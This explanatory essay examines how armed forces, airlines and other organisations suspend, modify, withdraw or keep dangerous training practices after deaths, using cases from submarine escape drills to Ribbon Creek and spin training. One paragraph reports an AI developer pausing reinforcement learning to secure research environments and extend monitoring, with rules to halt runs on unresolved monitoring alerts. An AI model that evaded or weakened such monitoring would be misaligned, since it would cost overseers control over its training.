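# How organisations withdraw or keep risky practices after accidents

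## What it means to withdraw, change or keep a practice

After an accident, the organisation responsible has to decide whether to stop, change, replace or keep the practice that led to it. Armed forces have faced this decision over endurance marches and escape drills, oil and chemical companies over how they run their plants, aircraft makers over automated controls and, in 2026, AI developers over how they train and test their models. The practice may go on endangering people for decades after the accident.

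A practice is a routine for training, testing or operating that somebody in an organisation has the authority to end. Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines* describes routines as the "repetitive, recognizable patterns of interdependent action" by which organisations get their work done. An incident is an event that caused harm or showed that harm was possible, and a near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not.

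An organisation can deal thoroughly with an incident without changing the practice involved. A British Army general told the House of Commons Defence Committee, whose report *Beyond endurance?* (2016) examined deaths in military training, that he had removed one commander after a safety incident. Removing a commander is a suitable response when somebody departed from a sound procedure, but a poor one when the procedure itself was at fault. Penny Mordaunt, then armed forces minister, told the committee that most failures came from departures from sound procedure, from putting the wrong person in charge, or from problems with the environment or the equipment. David Snowball of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had formally censured the military three times in ten years, and he thought the organisation was at fault each time.

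### Six outcomes

Submarine escape training has gone through all six outcomes that a practice can have. In pressurised training, the trainee enters a flooded chamber at the bottom of a deep tank and floats up through the water, as a sailor leaving a sunken submarine would. Air in the trainee's lungs expands on the way up, so holding their breath can burst a lung.

- Suspended: the organisation stops for a time, with the decision on the practice's future still open. The Royal Navy suspended training in its tank at Gosport in March 1974, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament.
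- Modified: the practice continues under new limits or safeguards. That December a minister announced that the Gosport training would restart without its deepest ascent, from 100 feet, and with an upper age limit of 35.
- Withdrawn: the organisation ends the practice and has no plan to resume it. Pressurised ascents at Gosport stopped in 2012, as the Royal Navy's *End of era for Gosport's iconic submarine escape tower* (2020) records.
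- Kept: the practice continues without material change. In 1999 the Australian navy's Submarine Safety Board endorsed carrying on with pressurised ascents, a former trainee recalled in The Strategist's *Is pressurised submarine escape training really too dangerous?* (2019).
- Replaced: the practice ends because another method now serves the same purpose. By January 2019 the Australian navy had given up the ascents for a new training package.
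- Reinstated: the organisation brings back a practice it had withdrawn. The US Navy returned to pressurised escape training after years without it, and the US Department of War has described the two-day class that students take at Groton, Connecticut.

In health research, Norton and Chambers (2020) give a similar list in *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions*, which distinguishes removing a treatment, replacing it, reducing its use and restricting it. All four actions apply to treatments already judged inappropriate. After an accident, people usually disagree about whether the practice is inappropriate, so pausing, keeping and reinstating it need separate categories.

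The label also depends on how broadly the practice is defined. The Royal Navy withdrew pressurised ascents in 2012 but went on using the same tank for unpressurised drills until it moved the work to a new centre at Faslane, in Scotland. It therefore changed escape training as a whole but did not withdraw it. The label is most useful when applied to the narrowest activity that carries the danger, because an organisation can truthfully say that it has kept its training when it has ended the part that killed people, or that it has reformed its training when it has left that part unchanged.

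### What deaths, inquiries and bad publicity can force

After a death, an organisation faces procedures it cannot easily refuse. When a member of the British armed forces dies, the law requires a service inquiry unless the authority responsible for convening it believes there is nothing of consequence to learn. If a coroner holds an inquest and believes that action could prevent future deaths, they must report this to whoever could act, and the Ministry of Defence then has 56 days to reply. The HSE may also investigate. Its heaviest sanction against the ministry is a Crown Censure, which Snowball described as the equivalent of a prosecution.

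These procedures do not oblige the ministry to end the practice. A coroner can ask it to review a policy but cannot make recommendations about particular equipment, and the ministry can reply with its reasons for declining. The HSE cannot take it to court, because Crown bodies have immunity from formal enforcement. Corporate manslaughter law also excludes much military training. Under section 4 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, the ministry owes no relevant duty of care for hazardous training considered necessary to keep the forces effective, so a dangerous course fits the exemption better the more firmly the forces believe in it. Individuals remain liable under service law, but between 2010 and early 2016 military prosecutors brought only seven cases over training, exercises and selection.

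Inquiries add facts and call for a response. The Defence Committee published its findings in April 2016. Two months later, ministers agreed in the *Government Response to the Committee's Third Report of Session 2015–16* (2016) that military training is inherently hazardous. The committee had also asked Parliament to allow the ministry to be prosecuted after a Crown Censure, but the 2007 exemption still stands.

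A full public inquiry cannot compel anyone to act on its recommendations either. Its findings have no legal effect, according to the explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, and its purpose is to restore confidence by investigating the facts and recommending ways to prevent a recurrence. Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued in the New Statesman (2025) that survivors and victims have to do most of the work of getting recommendations carried out, by pressing politicians through the media. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is in much the same position. An organisation that receives one of its recommendations must state formally what it will or will not do, and why, but need not do what the board proposes, as the FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes. The board tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* that it "can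 only make recommendations".

Damage to reputation sets no deadline and requires no particular form of reply. Much of its effect is on the earlier decision about whether to investigate at all. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2010) used British data to model when politicians appoint inquiries into public crises, and found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity strongly influenced the choice. Public fear can also end a practice that relies on volunteers, who can refuse to take part, unlike recruits on a compulsory course. When the US government tried to restart smallpox vaccination for health workers in 2003, the effort failed partly because people feared complications, according to Science News' *Vaccine controversy*.

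An organisation can repair its reputation without changing the practice. The Defence Committee found "no systemic failings" in military training, but found that some members of the public doubted whether the forces took their duty of care seriously. It told the ministry to change that perception, and also made proposals on safety.

### How to tell whether a practice ended

Written policy is the easiest evidence to find, but it can mislead because it does not show how well people carry it out. British military policy already required risk assessments when the Defence Committee began its work. Philippa Tuckman, a solicitor who represents injured service personnel, told the MPs that the ones she had seen were templates full of "tick boxes". Brigadier Matthew Porter, who had commanded the Royal Marines' training centre, described bad practice as printing out last year's assessment and changing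 the dates. Mordaunt thought that staff did the assessments well, but the committee concluded that the quality varied.

Evidence of what happens in practice includes timetables, equipment, the accounts of trainees and instructors, and the records of later accidents, and it also needs careful reading. DVIDS's *Submarine Escape Surface Survival Training* (2025), a set of official US military photographs, shows students practising survival on the surface of the water at the Groton escape facility in December 2025. The facility was in use, but the photographs don't show whether the US Navy kept pressurised ascents there after three trainees suffered gas embolisms (bubbles in the bloodstream) within a few months in 2018 and 2019.

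Whether a practice counts as withdrawn, changed or kept can also depend on when it is checked. A check after one year shows which suspensions have quietly ended and which promises have stalled. After five years, many of the people who remember the accident have moved on, and research on how organisations forget suggests that safeguards relying on their memory are most vulnerable then. After ten years, budgets, equipment and leadership may have changed, but a check can still come before a practice is withdrawn or replaced. The Royal Navy suspended its ascents in 1974, resumed them, and withdrew them 38 years after the suspension. In 2019 the Australian navy replaced a practice that its safety board had endorsed in 1999. Few official bodies look back over such periods, although the House of Commons Defence Committee held at least two follow-up sessions on its 2016 report.

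An announced pause is weak evidence of withdrawal because the organisation still has the staff, equipment and need that the practice served. The Royal Navy's 1974 review concluded that practical training greatly improved a submariner's chance of a safe ascent, and the navy planned to restart the training within a year of stopping it.

In a recent parallel, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by rewarding the outcomes its developer wants. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company had used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI therefore suspended that run and changed how it does reinforcement learning,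 but never proposed to give the method up. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's operating rules now require staff to halt a training run or test if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert about it is false.

A pause is more significant when the organisation also gives up the means of resuming, for instance by closing the facility or reassigning the instructors. It is slightly more significant when the organisation names in advance who will decide whether to resume and on what grounds.

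### The break-even test for a dangerous drill

Ending a practice can cause deaths. Peru's government stopped submarine escape training to save money, and when the submarine Pacocha sank in 1988, several of the 22 men trapped inside were injured, some fatally, because they did not know the escape system, according to The Strategist. Useful public health programmes are also stopped. Almost 40% of evidence-based programmes in US state health departments end when they should continue, according to *So what?* (2025), a review of research on putting evidence into practice.

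For a drill that rehearses an emergency, a simple calculation separates the two kinds of mistake. Let q be the chance that a trainee dies in training, p the chance that the trainee later meets the real emergency, and s the cut in the risk of death that practice brings. If 50% of untrained people would die in the emergency and 30% of trained people would, s is 0.2. Among N trainees, the drill kills N × q. Later N × p of them meet the emergency, and practice saves N × p × s. The drill saves lives on balance if

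p × s > q.

All the figures below are invented. They assume 100,000 trainees, s = 0.2 and q = 1 in 50,000.

| | p = 1 in 2,000 | p = 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees who later meet the emergency | 50 | 5 |
| Lives that practice saves | 10 | 1 |
| Deaths in training | 2 | 2 |
| Balance | 8 lives saved | 1 life lost |

The drill is equally dangerous in both columns, but the emergency is rarer in the second. Once p falls below q divided by s, which here is 1 in 10,000, the drill causes more harm than it prevents. Routine smallpox vaccination in the United States is an example. As the disease became rarer, specialists began to argue that the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, and routine vaccination ended by 1972.

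The main argument against withdrawing such drills, made in the Strategist article, is that avoiding the risk in training merely transfers it to the next person who has to escape for real. That is true of the person in the escape tower, but most trainees will never be in one. Whether the transfer causes more deaths than it prevents depends on p, which the article does not estimate.

By the same test, modifying or replacing a drill can be better than either keeping or withdrawing it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a version with no fatal risk gave s = 0.18 instead of 0.2. With p at 1 in 2,000, it would save 9 lives per 100,000 trainees, while the dangerous version would save a net 8. The Royal Navy's review made a similar judgement in 1974, when it found that dropping the deepest ascent would not significantly reduce the training's effectiveness.

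Real values are hard to obtain. The Royal Navy counts more than 150,000 uses of the Gosport tank in 66 years and one British submarine lost in that time, HMS Artemis, which sank at its moorings in 1971 without casualties. That suggests p is small for British crews in peacetime, but it is weak evidence about wartime. For q, The Strategist cites Turkish research that recorded 41,183 training ascents without serious injury. This doesn't rule out some risk. If the true rate were 1 serious injury in 14,000 ascents, about one in twenty runs of that length would still have none.

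The calculation counts only deaths. Injuries, and the risk to instructors who make the ascent repeatedly, would have to be added separately. It also does not suit an endurance march used to select soldiers, because the march does not rehearse one rare emergency. The pressures on organisations do not depend on the calculation's result. A death in training leads to an inquest and perhaps headlines, but no event marks a fall in p, so an organisation may withdraw a drill that still saves lives and keep one that no longer does.

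### The selection problem

Most of the well-documented cases drew an inquiry, and accidents that draw inquiries are not a random sample. Between January 2000 and July 2015 the British forces recorded 125 deaths in training and exercises, while the HSE carried out 36 investigations into training, exercises and selection, 23 of which involved a death. The gap is partly explained by the fact that one investigation can cover several deaths, some of the deaths came from disease, and the HSE has no jurisdiction over exercises abroad, where 55 of the 135 deaths up to February 2016 took place. But if politicians also weigh blame and media attention when they appoint inquiries, as Sulitzeanu-Kenan found, the fullest records will come from accidents that caused embarrassment.

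The record leaves out practices that organisations quietly ended to save money, and many that continued after a death few people noticed. The share of documented practices that organisations withdrew therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of all dangerous practices that they withdraw. Detailed cases are better evidence of how organisations reached a decision than of how common that decision is.

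Totals that include every death avoid this problem but are hard to interpret. Forces News reported that the British total had reached 166 by the end of August 2025, which means 31 deaths in the nine and a half years after February 2016, or about three a year, compared with about eight a year before. The forces also shrank over the period, so it is impossible to tell from the totals alone how much of the fall, if any, is due to safer training.

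## Armed forces after deaths and scandals, 1942 to 1956

In the spring of 1942, instructors at the British Army's battle schools fired live ammunition near soldiers and tried to make them hate the enemy. By the end of May the army had withdrawn the hate training but kept the live fire, which was far more likely to kill somebody. This suggests that public attention is more likely to end practices that look cruel than practices that are dangerous. That claim fits the battle schools better than the nerve agent tests at Porton Down in 1953 or the drownings at Ribbon Creek in 1956.

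### British battle schools, 1942

After the evacuation from Dunkirk in 1940, General Sir Harold Alexander wrote tactical notes that became the basis of a new way of teaching infantry. According to a London report of April 1942, held by the National Library of New Zealand, every infantry division would have its own battle school. The schools taught battle drill, in which small groups of soldiers rehearsed fixed responses to common situations. In the version described in *Battle School Training*, the instructor shouted "Under fire" and the soldiers called out each step as they did it: get down, crawl, observe, take up firing positions. Martin McLane, a sergeant-level veteran of the 1940 campaign in France, thought battle drill controlled men in action better than the methods he had learned before.

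The schools also practised "battle inoculation", which the University of Kent's *Harvey Dreaver*, a note on a soldier who took such a course, defines as exposing men in training to the sights and noises of battle. The schools used live ammunition for the noise, and some used blood for the sights. At a school in south-east England that April, correspondents found instructors plastering troops with animal blood, loudspeakers roaring hate slogans and a gallery of pictures of German atrocities, according to *Battle Schools*, a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. Every exercise there used live ammunition.

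Lionel Wigram, a leading promoter of the schools, favoured hate training. Instructors shouted "Kill!" and "Hate!" during attack exercises and took men round slaughterhouses. The blood and slogans caused distress, and some trainees fainted or vomited, according to *The British & Canadian Infantry in Normandy 1944*, an amateur history. According to the same history, the army loosened its safety rules for live firing in February 1942. It expected casualties and set limits on the losses it would accept, including deaths, before it knew how many there would be.

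After the press visit, J. H. Cockburn, Moderator of the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland, wrote to the War Office to object to hate training. On 23 May, 27 days after the correspondents' report, newspapers announced that General Sir Bernard Paget, who commanded the army's forces in Britain, was stopping it. Papers Past's *British Army* reported that Cockburn had read the Assembly a letter from Paget. Paget was writing to all the army commanders under him to condemn strong language in the battle schools and attempts to produce hate.

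Paget objected partly on practical grounds. He argued in a letter that troops "will respond to a lead" but that abuse would not drive them on. He thought non-commissioned officers swearing at officers on the course was most harmful to discipline. He also criticised the attempt to produce "a blood lust, or hate, during training". TracesOfWar's *Battle School the Real Thing in Training* quotes the letter from a wartime magazine.

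The army treated noise and live fire separately from hate training. In March 1942 a psychiatrist attended a demonstration of "noise training" at Ripon and suggested another experiment, which the War Office arranged at Warley, in Essex, in May. Paget ended hate training that same month. In June he ordered commanding officers to attend battle schools themselves, according to *Battle Schools*, a later cable in Papers Past. A battle school was still running in Scotland in December 1943. By then the army had withdrawn hate training, at least on paper, but kept exercises under fire.

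In wartime, live fire was also much easier to defend under the break-even test, because an infantryman training in 1942 was likely to face it in battle. If half the trainees went on to fight and the exercises killed 1 in 1,000 trainees (both figures are invented), practice would have to cut the risk of death in battle by only 0.2 percentage points to break even. It is uncertain whether practice helped that much, since Place, in *Military Training in the British Army, 1940-1944*, traced the army's tactical weakness in Normandy to flaws in its training in Britain. Hate training killed few people, if any, but Paget thought it harmed discipline and brought no benefit.

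The battle schools help test the claim about cruelty because the same newspaper reports described both the blood and the live ammunition, and the army dropped only the blood. Still, publicity may have hastened a decision that the army was already close to making. Hate training had caused unease inside the War Office, and Paget had military reasons for ending it. Armies also don't always drop a practice that is visibly cruel. In the same year the US Army adopted training meant to produce an "induced urge to hate the enemy", and it put more emphasis on German atrocities as the war went on, according to Schneider's *Making Killers*. The two allied armies made opposite decisions about a similar method, so its cruelty cannot fully explain why the British dropped it.

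### Nerve agent tests at Porton Down, 1953

Porton Down, the British military's chemical research centre in Wiltshire, tested nerve agents on volunteers from the armed forces. These chemicals disrupt signals from nerves to muscles and can stop a person breathing. Scientists exposed 349 volunteers, including Ronald Maddison, to sarin in tests to establish its lethal dose, according to The Independent's *Porton Down volunteer 'unlawfully killed'*.

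Maddison was a 20-year-old leading aircraftman in the Royal Air Force. On 6 May 1953 the scientists poured 200 milligrams of liquid sarin onto two layers of uniform cloth tied to his arm, and he lost consciousness within half an hour, according to the University of Kent's *Cold War at Porton Down*. He had no pulse by 11 a.m., and staff stopped trying to revive him at 1.30 p.m., BBC News reported from the later inquest.

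The public learned almost nothing. The coroner held the inquest in secret, on grounds of national security, and recorded death by misadventure, meaning an accident during a lawful activity. According to a later BBC News report, Maddison's father agreed to say only that his son had died in "an unfortunate accident while on duty". Newspapers did not cover the death, so the pressure on Porton Down came from inside government.

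Porton Down stopped all its human experiments for at least about three months, and officials told the prime minister, Winston Churchill. After an August 1953 report on Maddison's death, it resumed exposing volunteer servicemen to nerve agents under new guidelines that cut the sarin dose from the 200 milligrams he had received to 5 milligrams.

This case fits poorly with the claim that public attention lets dangerous practices survive, because the scientists reduced the danger without any public attention. One likely reason is that the fault was easy to state as a number. They could lower the dose and continue the research without anyone conceding that the research itself was wrong. Publicity in 1953 might have ended the tests altogether, or it might have led to the same cut in dose.

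Although the dose fell, secrecy kept the dispute over Maddison's consent from a public hearing for half a century. His family believe he thought he was helping to find a cure for the common cold, while the government maintained that he had given informed consent. Continuing complaints from former volunteers led Wiltshire Police to open an investigation in 1999, and in 2002 the High Court quashed the original verdict and ordered another inquest. BBC News' *Nerve gas death was 'unlawful'* (2004) reported that, after 64 days of evidence, the jury found that Maddison had died from the "application of a nerve agent in a non-therapeutic experiment" and that the killing was unlawful.

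The Ministry of Defence obtained permission to challenge the verdict, then settled with the family in February 2006. It admitted gross negligence, according to Statewatch's *Sarin death settlement angers veterans* (2006). But it also won a concession that there was "insufficient evidence" that Maddison had not consented, according to The Independent's *MoD reaches deal on nerve gas death*. The family received £100,000, according to LCCSA's *In the Media*, a press digest from a London solicitors' association. In 2008 the ministry apologised to 360 other veterans of the tests and agreed to pay them £3 million, or about £8,300 each if shared equally.

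The 200-milligram tests had already ended by the time of the publicity, which changed the official account of the death and brought compensation. According to *The Truth About Porton Down*, the government's own account, Porton Down still runs trials with volunteers, and the Ministry of Defence's research ethics committees must approve each one. It describes Maddison as the only member of the British forces to have died as a direct result of the experiments there. That is some evidence that the lower limits worked, although a count of deaths leaves out the illnesses that former volunteers blamed on the tests.

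The break-even test does not help in judging the experiments. A submariner in an escape tower accepts a risk to learn a skill that may later save his own life, whereas any benefit from putting sarin on Maddison's sleeve would have gone to other people. A smaller dose reduces the risk to the volunteer but does not resolve whether he understood it, so consent remained the harder issue in 2006.

### Ribbon Creek, 1956

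Drill instructors at Parris Island, the US Marine Corps' recruit depot in South Carolina, had almost absolute power over their platoons and very little supervision, in the judgement of John C. Stevens III, whose research Preston (2002) summarised in *Ribbon Creek tragedy still ripples through time*. On Sunday 8 April 1956 Staff Sergeant Matthew McKeon decided that discipline in his platoon was slack. He had been drinking in the barracks that afternoon, and in the evening he marched 74 recruits into Ribbon Creek, a tidal stream behind the rifle ranges, although he knew that some could not swim. Several stepped into a hole where the water was over their heads, the platoon panicked and six men drowned.

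It is unclear whether such marches were an established practice. McKeon testified that they were traditional, common and meant to develop discipline, and that he had been on one as a recruit, though not through Ribbon Creek. No order prohibited them there. Stevens could not establish how often they had happened, but he thought they were probably rare because a platoon needed so much time to clean up afterwards. The march is best understood as an occasional punishment that the depot tolerated, and as a small part of more common misconduct. Paschall (2001), in *Book Review*, lists routine slapping of recruits and drill instructors who drank on duty among the things that the case exposed.

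The drownings were national news within days. Members of Congress demanded an investigation into the Marine Corps' basic training, as Time's *Death in Ribbon Creek* reported. The Corps had particular reason to worry, since some people in Washington wanted to abolish it or fold it into the Army. Its commandant, General Randolph Pate, went to Parris Island and asked Congress to hold off its own investigation, according to US Deadly Events' *Marine recruits drown, night swamp march, Ribbon Creek, Parris Isl., SC*. To persuade Congress, he had to show that the Corps could reform itself.

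The court of inquiry at Parris Island had found the supervision and training programme adequate and held McKeon solely to blame, but Pate overrode that conclusion. On 1 May he reported on the deaths and the Corps' response to the Senate Armed Services Committee (Senate Committee on Armed Services, *Report of Commandant of Marine Corps on Parris Island Incident*, 1956). By 7 May Brigadier General Wallace Greene had taken over recruit training and was reporting directly to Pate, which left the depot's commander with little more than service troops, according to Papers Past's *Shake-Up in the Marines*. The full congressional investigation never took place.

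Pate handled the prosecution less well. He told a reporter that McKeon would be punished to the fullest extent of the law, and he lost the power to convene the court-martial because of such remarks. He later testified for the defence. On 4 August the court acquitted McKeon of manslaughter and of oppressing his troops, but convicted him of negligent homicide and drinking on duty. It sentenced him to a fine of $270, nine months' hard labour and a bad-conduct discharge. Navy Secretary Charles Thomas cut the hard labour to three months, cancelled the fine and the discharge, and let McKeon stay in the Corps as a private, as Time's *The Road Back* reported.

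The depot's own history, by Marine Corps Recruit Depot Parris Island, sets out what changed:

- **Supervision:** Officers chosen for the new recruit training command were to "supervise and monitor but not to supplant" the drill instructors.
- **Staffing:** The Corps selected drill instructors more carefully and assigned three to each platoon instead of two. According to Preston, however, McKeon's platoon already had three.
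- **Methods:** Drill instructors were to use persuasion, psychology and leadership as alternatives to pure aggression.
- **Struggling recruits:** The depot set up separate platoons for men who were overweight, weak, slow to learn or unwilling, so that they could catch up and return to normal training.
- **Openness:** Civilians and journalists could visit the base and watch.

Recruit training kept much of its hardship and in some ways became harder. Greene's physical training programme took 84 hours, the depot built an obstacle course called the Confidence Course in 1958, and by 1960 basic training had lengthened from 10 weeks to 12. Drill instructors still ran their platoons. The compulsory standard curriculum gave them no obvious opportunity to improvise a night march, so in effect the Corps withdrew the march and modified the rest of the training.

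In this case, publicity led an organisation to address a dangerous practice. But the march was cruel as well as dangerous, so it is unclear whether Pate acted because of the cruelty or the danger. The threat to the Corps itself explains his response at least as well, since reform gave Congress a reason to leave recruit training to the Marines.

### Recruit abuse after the Ribbon Creek reforms

In 1972 General Robert Barrow inspected the medical facilities at Parris Island and learned that staff had treated 23 recruits for broken jaws that year. The recorded cause was falls in the shower, which Barrow did not believe. Packard (2017), a historian at the Marine Corps' staff college, found in *Congress and the Marine Corps* that Corps headquarters refused to act.

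The Corps had also lowered its entry standards during the Vietnam War and kept them low afterwards to maintain its numbers. It limited how many recruits the depots could dismiss. Drill instructors therefore had to push through men who were unlikely to pass.

In December 1975 Lynn McClure, a recruit who weighed 115 pounds, was in a "motivation" platoon at the San Diego depot, the kind of unit that Parris Island had set up after 1956 for recruits who resisted training. When McClure refused to take part in a mock bayonet fight with padded poles, his drill instructor, Staff Sergeant Harold Bronson, ordered other recruits to beat him, according to Time's *The Corps on Trial*. McClure died the following March. A court-martial acquitted Bronson of involuntary manslaughter, maltreatment and assault.

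Time also reported that 1,072 legal actions against drill instructors since 1970 had ended in conviction or a lesser punishment, when about 1,150 instructors were on duty on any given day. That is roughly 170 cases a year, or one each year for every seven posts. The figure shows that the reforms had not ended abuse, but it covers only the cases that commanders pursued and cannot show whether abuse had fallen between 1956 and 1970.

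Congress held hearings in May 1976, and this time the Corps changed the conditions that had made abuse likely. It cut platoons from 90 recruits to 75, removed 68 hours from the programme and gave recruits an hour of free time each evening. It also let the depots dismiss more recruits. In some cases the share who left rose from 10% to 25%, and Packard attributes a substantial fall in abuse to the option of dismissing poor performers. The Corps also repeated measures from 1956, sending 84 more officers to supervise training and inviting the public to watch.

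Packard doubts that the Corps would have gone so far without pressure from Congress. Barrow, who helped design the changes, feared that Congress would otherwise write the rules for recruit training itself. The Corps' leaders had known about the broken jaws for about four years, but they made these changes after deaths and a shooting had put the depots back in the news.

The history of the depots partly reverses the claim about cruelty and danger. After 1956 the Corps dealt with the hazard that had made headlines, while drill instructors went on hitting recruits where outsiders could not see. Organisations seem to stop practices the public can see, whether cruel or dangerous, for as long as the public is watching. The 1942 case also fits this explanation, because the army had let reporters see the blood and hear the slogans.

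Supervision was also hard to keep up. By 2002 the special command that Pate had created had become an ordinary regiment under the depot's control, although every new drill instructor still studied Ribbon Creek in class. In 2016 a recruit named Raheel Siddiqui died at Parris Island. Investigators found hazing, unclear procedures for recording allegations of abuse and "inadequate supervision by leadership" in his training company, according to RallyPoint's *Marines find culture of hazing, abuse at boot camp after recruit's death*. The Corps responded with firings and suspensions.

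## Emergency drills in aircraft and submarines, 1949 to the present

The US Marine Corps lost no training it needed when it stopped marching recruits into creeks at night. Dropping the most dangerous drills for pilots and submariners is a harder choice, because those drills rehearse emergencies that kill people who handle them badly. A student pilot can crash while practising recovery from a spin, and a sailor can tear a lung while practising escape from a sunken submarine. US regulators stopped requiring spin training for most pilots, and airlines moved their riskiest drills into simulators. Navies with similar escape tanks have made opposite decisions about escape training.

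### Spin training for private pilots

A spin starts with a stall. If the pilot raises the nose too far, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the airflow breaks away from its upper surface, and it loses much of its lift. If the nose is also swinging sideways, one wing stalls more deeply than the other and drops, and the aircraft descends in a tight corkscrew. To recover, the pilot usually closes the throttle, centres the ailerons, presses the rudder pedal against the rotation and moves the control column forward. Pulling the column back, which is the instinctive reaction, keeps the wing stalled.

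Until 1949 anyone who wanted a private pilot's licence in the United States had to practise spins. That year regulators replaced the requirement with instruction in preventing stalls and recovering from them. They argued that spin practice had not made flying safer. They also hoped that flying schools would buy aircraft that resisted spinning, which would encourage manufacturers to build them. Trainee flight instructors still have to learn spins.

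Stalls and spins accounted for about 48% of fatal accidents in American private and light commercial flying from 1945 to 1948, and about 22% from 1967 to 1969. If other fatal accidents stayed equally frequent, fatal stalls and spins fell by roughly 69%, from 48 to about 15 for every 52 other fatal accidents.

Ending spin practice must account for some of that fall, since students and instructors no longer died practising spins, but it is unclear how much. The extra stall instruction began at the same time, and over the next 20 years schools replaced their pre-war and war-surplus machines with light aircraft that were harder to spin and warned the pilot of a stall. The frequency of other kinds of accident probably changed too, as more private pilots flew long distances and met bad weather. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that dropping the drill saved lives, though they are good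 evidence that it did not cause a disaster.

Supporters of bringing spins back argue that a pilot should not meet a first spin alone and without warning. They say a pilot who has only read about the recovery may freeze or pull back on the controls. The main objection is that most fatal spins begin too low for recovery. The AOPA Air Safety Foundation, an American pilots' safety group, studied 465 fatal stall and spin accidents from 1991 to 2000 and found that at least 80% began less than 1,000 feet above the ground. A light aircraft can lose about that much height in a single turn and recovery. On those figures, perfect recovery skills could have prevented at most about one in five of the accidents.

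Spin practice plausibly also teaches pilots to notice the conditions that lead to a spin, which would help at any height. But there are safer ways to teach this. In the 1970s a study for the FAA tried several kinds of extra instruction and found that the most effective was slow flight with realistic distractions, such as an instructor asking the student to find something on a map. Most pilots who stall by accident are distracted, and this exercise lets students practise flying while distracted without entering a spin.

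### Two engines out at New Orleans

Airline crews had a similar problem with engine failures. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 30 March 1967, a Delta Air Lines DC-8, a four-engined jet, was approaching New Orleans on a training flight. The instructor had throttled back two engines so that a trainee captain could practise landing without them. The crew lost control, and the aircraft crashed into houses and a motel near the airport. The crash killed all six people on board, including an FAA inspector, and 13 people on the ground, nine of them high school students from Wisconsin on a class trip.

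The NTSB attributed the crash to improper supervision by the instructor and to the way both pilots had used the flight and power controls. That explanation treats the accident as a departure from a sound procedure, but the procedure was also flawed because it put a heavy jet low over a city at night in a state where a small mistake could be fatal. The break-even test in its simplest form leaves out the people in the motel, who gained nothing from the trainee's skill and had not been asked to share the risk.

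Airlines kept practising engine failures in real aircraft after New Orleans. In July 1969 a TWA Boeing 707 crashed near Atlantic City during a drill with one engine throttled back, killing five crew members. In March 1971 a Western Air Lines Boeing 720 crashed in a similar exercise at Ontario, California, and another five died. In both cases a hydraulic fault left the pilots without control of the rudder, which they needed to counter the uneven thrust. The crews might have survived the fault if they had not been practising an engine failure.

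Airlines already had simulators, but the early ones were useful mainly for learning procedures and instrument flying. Pilots need to see the runway to practise landing, and the first visual systems showed it by moving a television camera over a scale model of an airport. In the 1970s computer-generated images began to replace the models. Digital computers could by then calculate an aircraft's response from measurements taken in flight tests, and hydraulic legs could tilt and shake the cockpit to match. Regulators could compare each manoeuvre in the simulator with the same manoeuvre in the real aircraft before approving the simulator. In 1980 the FAA adopted a plan that let airlines move more training into simulators as the simulators met stricter standards. At the highest standard, an experienced pilot could learn a new type of aircraft entirely in the simulator and first fly the real one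 with passengers aboard, beside a qualified captain.

Airlines had a financial reason to replace training flights with simulators even in years without accidents, because a jet on a training flight burns fuel and earns no fares. Simulators were also better for practising some emergencies, because an instructor could simulate a fire, or an engine failure at take-off, without endangering anybody. Few hazardous drills have a substitute as good as the simulator, which, in terms of the break-even test, cut deaths in training almost to zero and may also have increased the benefit of practice.

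Simulator training can still teach pilots the wrong response. In November 2001 American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after the first officer's rudder movements tore off the tail fin. The NTSB listed parts of the airline's training programme among the contributing causes. One of the airline's simulator exercises had exaggerated how violently another aircraft's wake could roll a large jet, which may have encouraged pilots to overreact.

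In February 2009 the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo pulled back on the controls when the stall warning activated, and 50 people died. Airline pilots at that time practised responding to the first warning of a stall but seldom to a full stall, partly because simulators were unreliable beyond the warning. Handling a full stall was part of what spins had been meant to teach before they were dropped from the private pilot's course sixty years earlier. The FAA later required airlines to teach full stalls in improved simulators, from 2019.

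### Why a submarine escape is dangerous to rehearse

Pilots can practise emergencies in a flight simulator without the risk of a crash, but submariners training in an escape tank have to undergo the change of pressure that causes injuries, because they must learn to cope with it.

Water pressure rises by about one atmosphere every 10 metres, so at 30 metres it is four times the pressure at the surface. The volume of a fixed amount of air is inversely proportional to its pressure, so six litres of air in the lungs at 30 metres would need 24 litres of space at the surface. Two-thirds of that expansion comes in the last 10 metres, where the volume doubles from 12 litres to 24. The trainee has to let air out all the way up, which is unnatural for someone who feels short of breath. In *What is the future of pressurised submarine escape training?* (2019), Frank Owen, a former Australian submarine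 officer, describes how Australian instructors demonstrated the expansion by releasing the bladder of a wine cask at the bottom of the tank. It always burst near the surface, however little air they put in it.

If air cannot get out of the lungs during an ascent, it tears them, an injury called pulmonary barotrauma. Bubbles can then enter the bloodstream and block arteries in the brain. This gas embolism is the main danger of the training. According to Knight and Williams's *A Medical View of Emergency Ascent Training* (1993), trainees at the tanks stand beside a recompression chamber for a few minutes after each ascent. If a trainee collapses or feels unwell, staff put them in the chamber within seconds and raise the pressure to the equivalent of 50 metres underwater, which shrinks the bubbles. Most casualties wake up during this treatment, but some do not.

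Escape training can cause a gas embolism even in shallow water. A case report reproduced on ScienceGate's *arterial gas embolism*, a page of research abstracts, describes a fit 26-year-old soldier who suffered a torn lung and a gas embolism in the brain while practising escape from a flooded vehicle. She had been breathing compressed air and had surfaced from a depth of 1.2 metres or less. She recovered almost completely.

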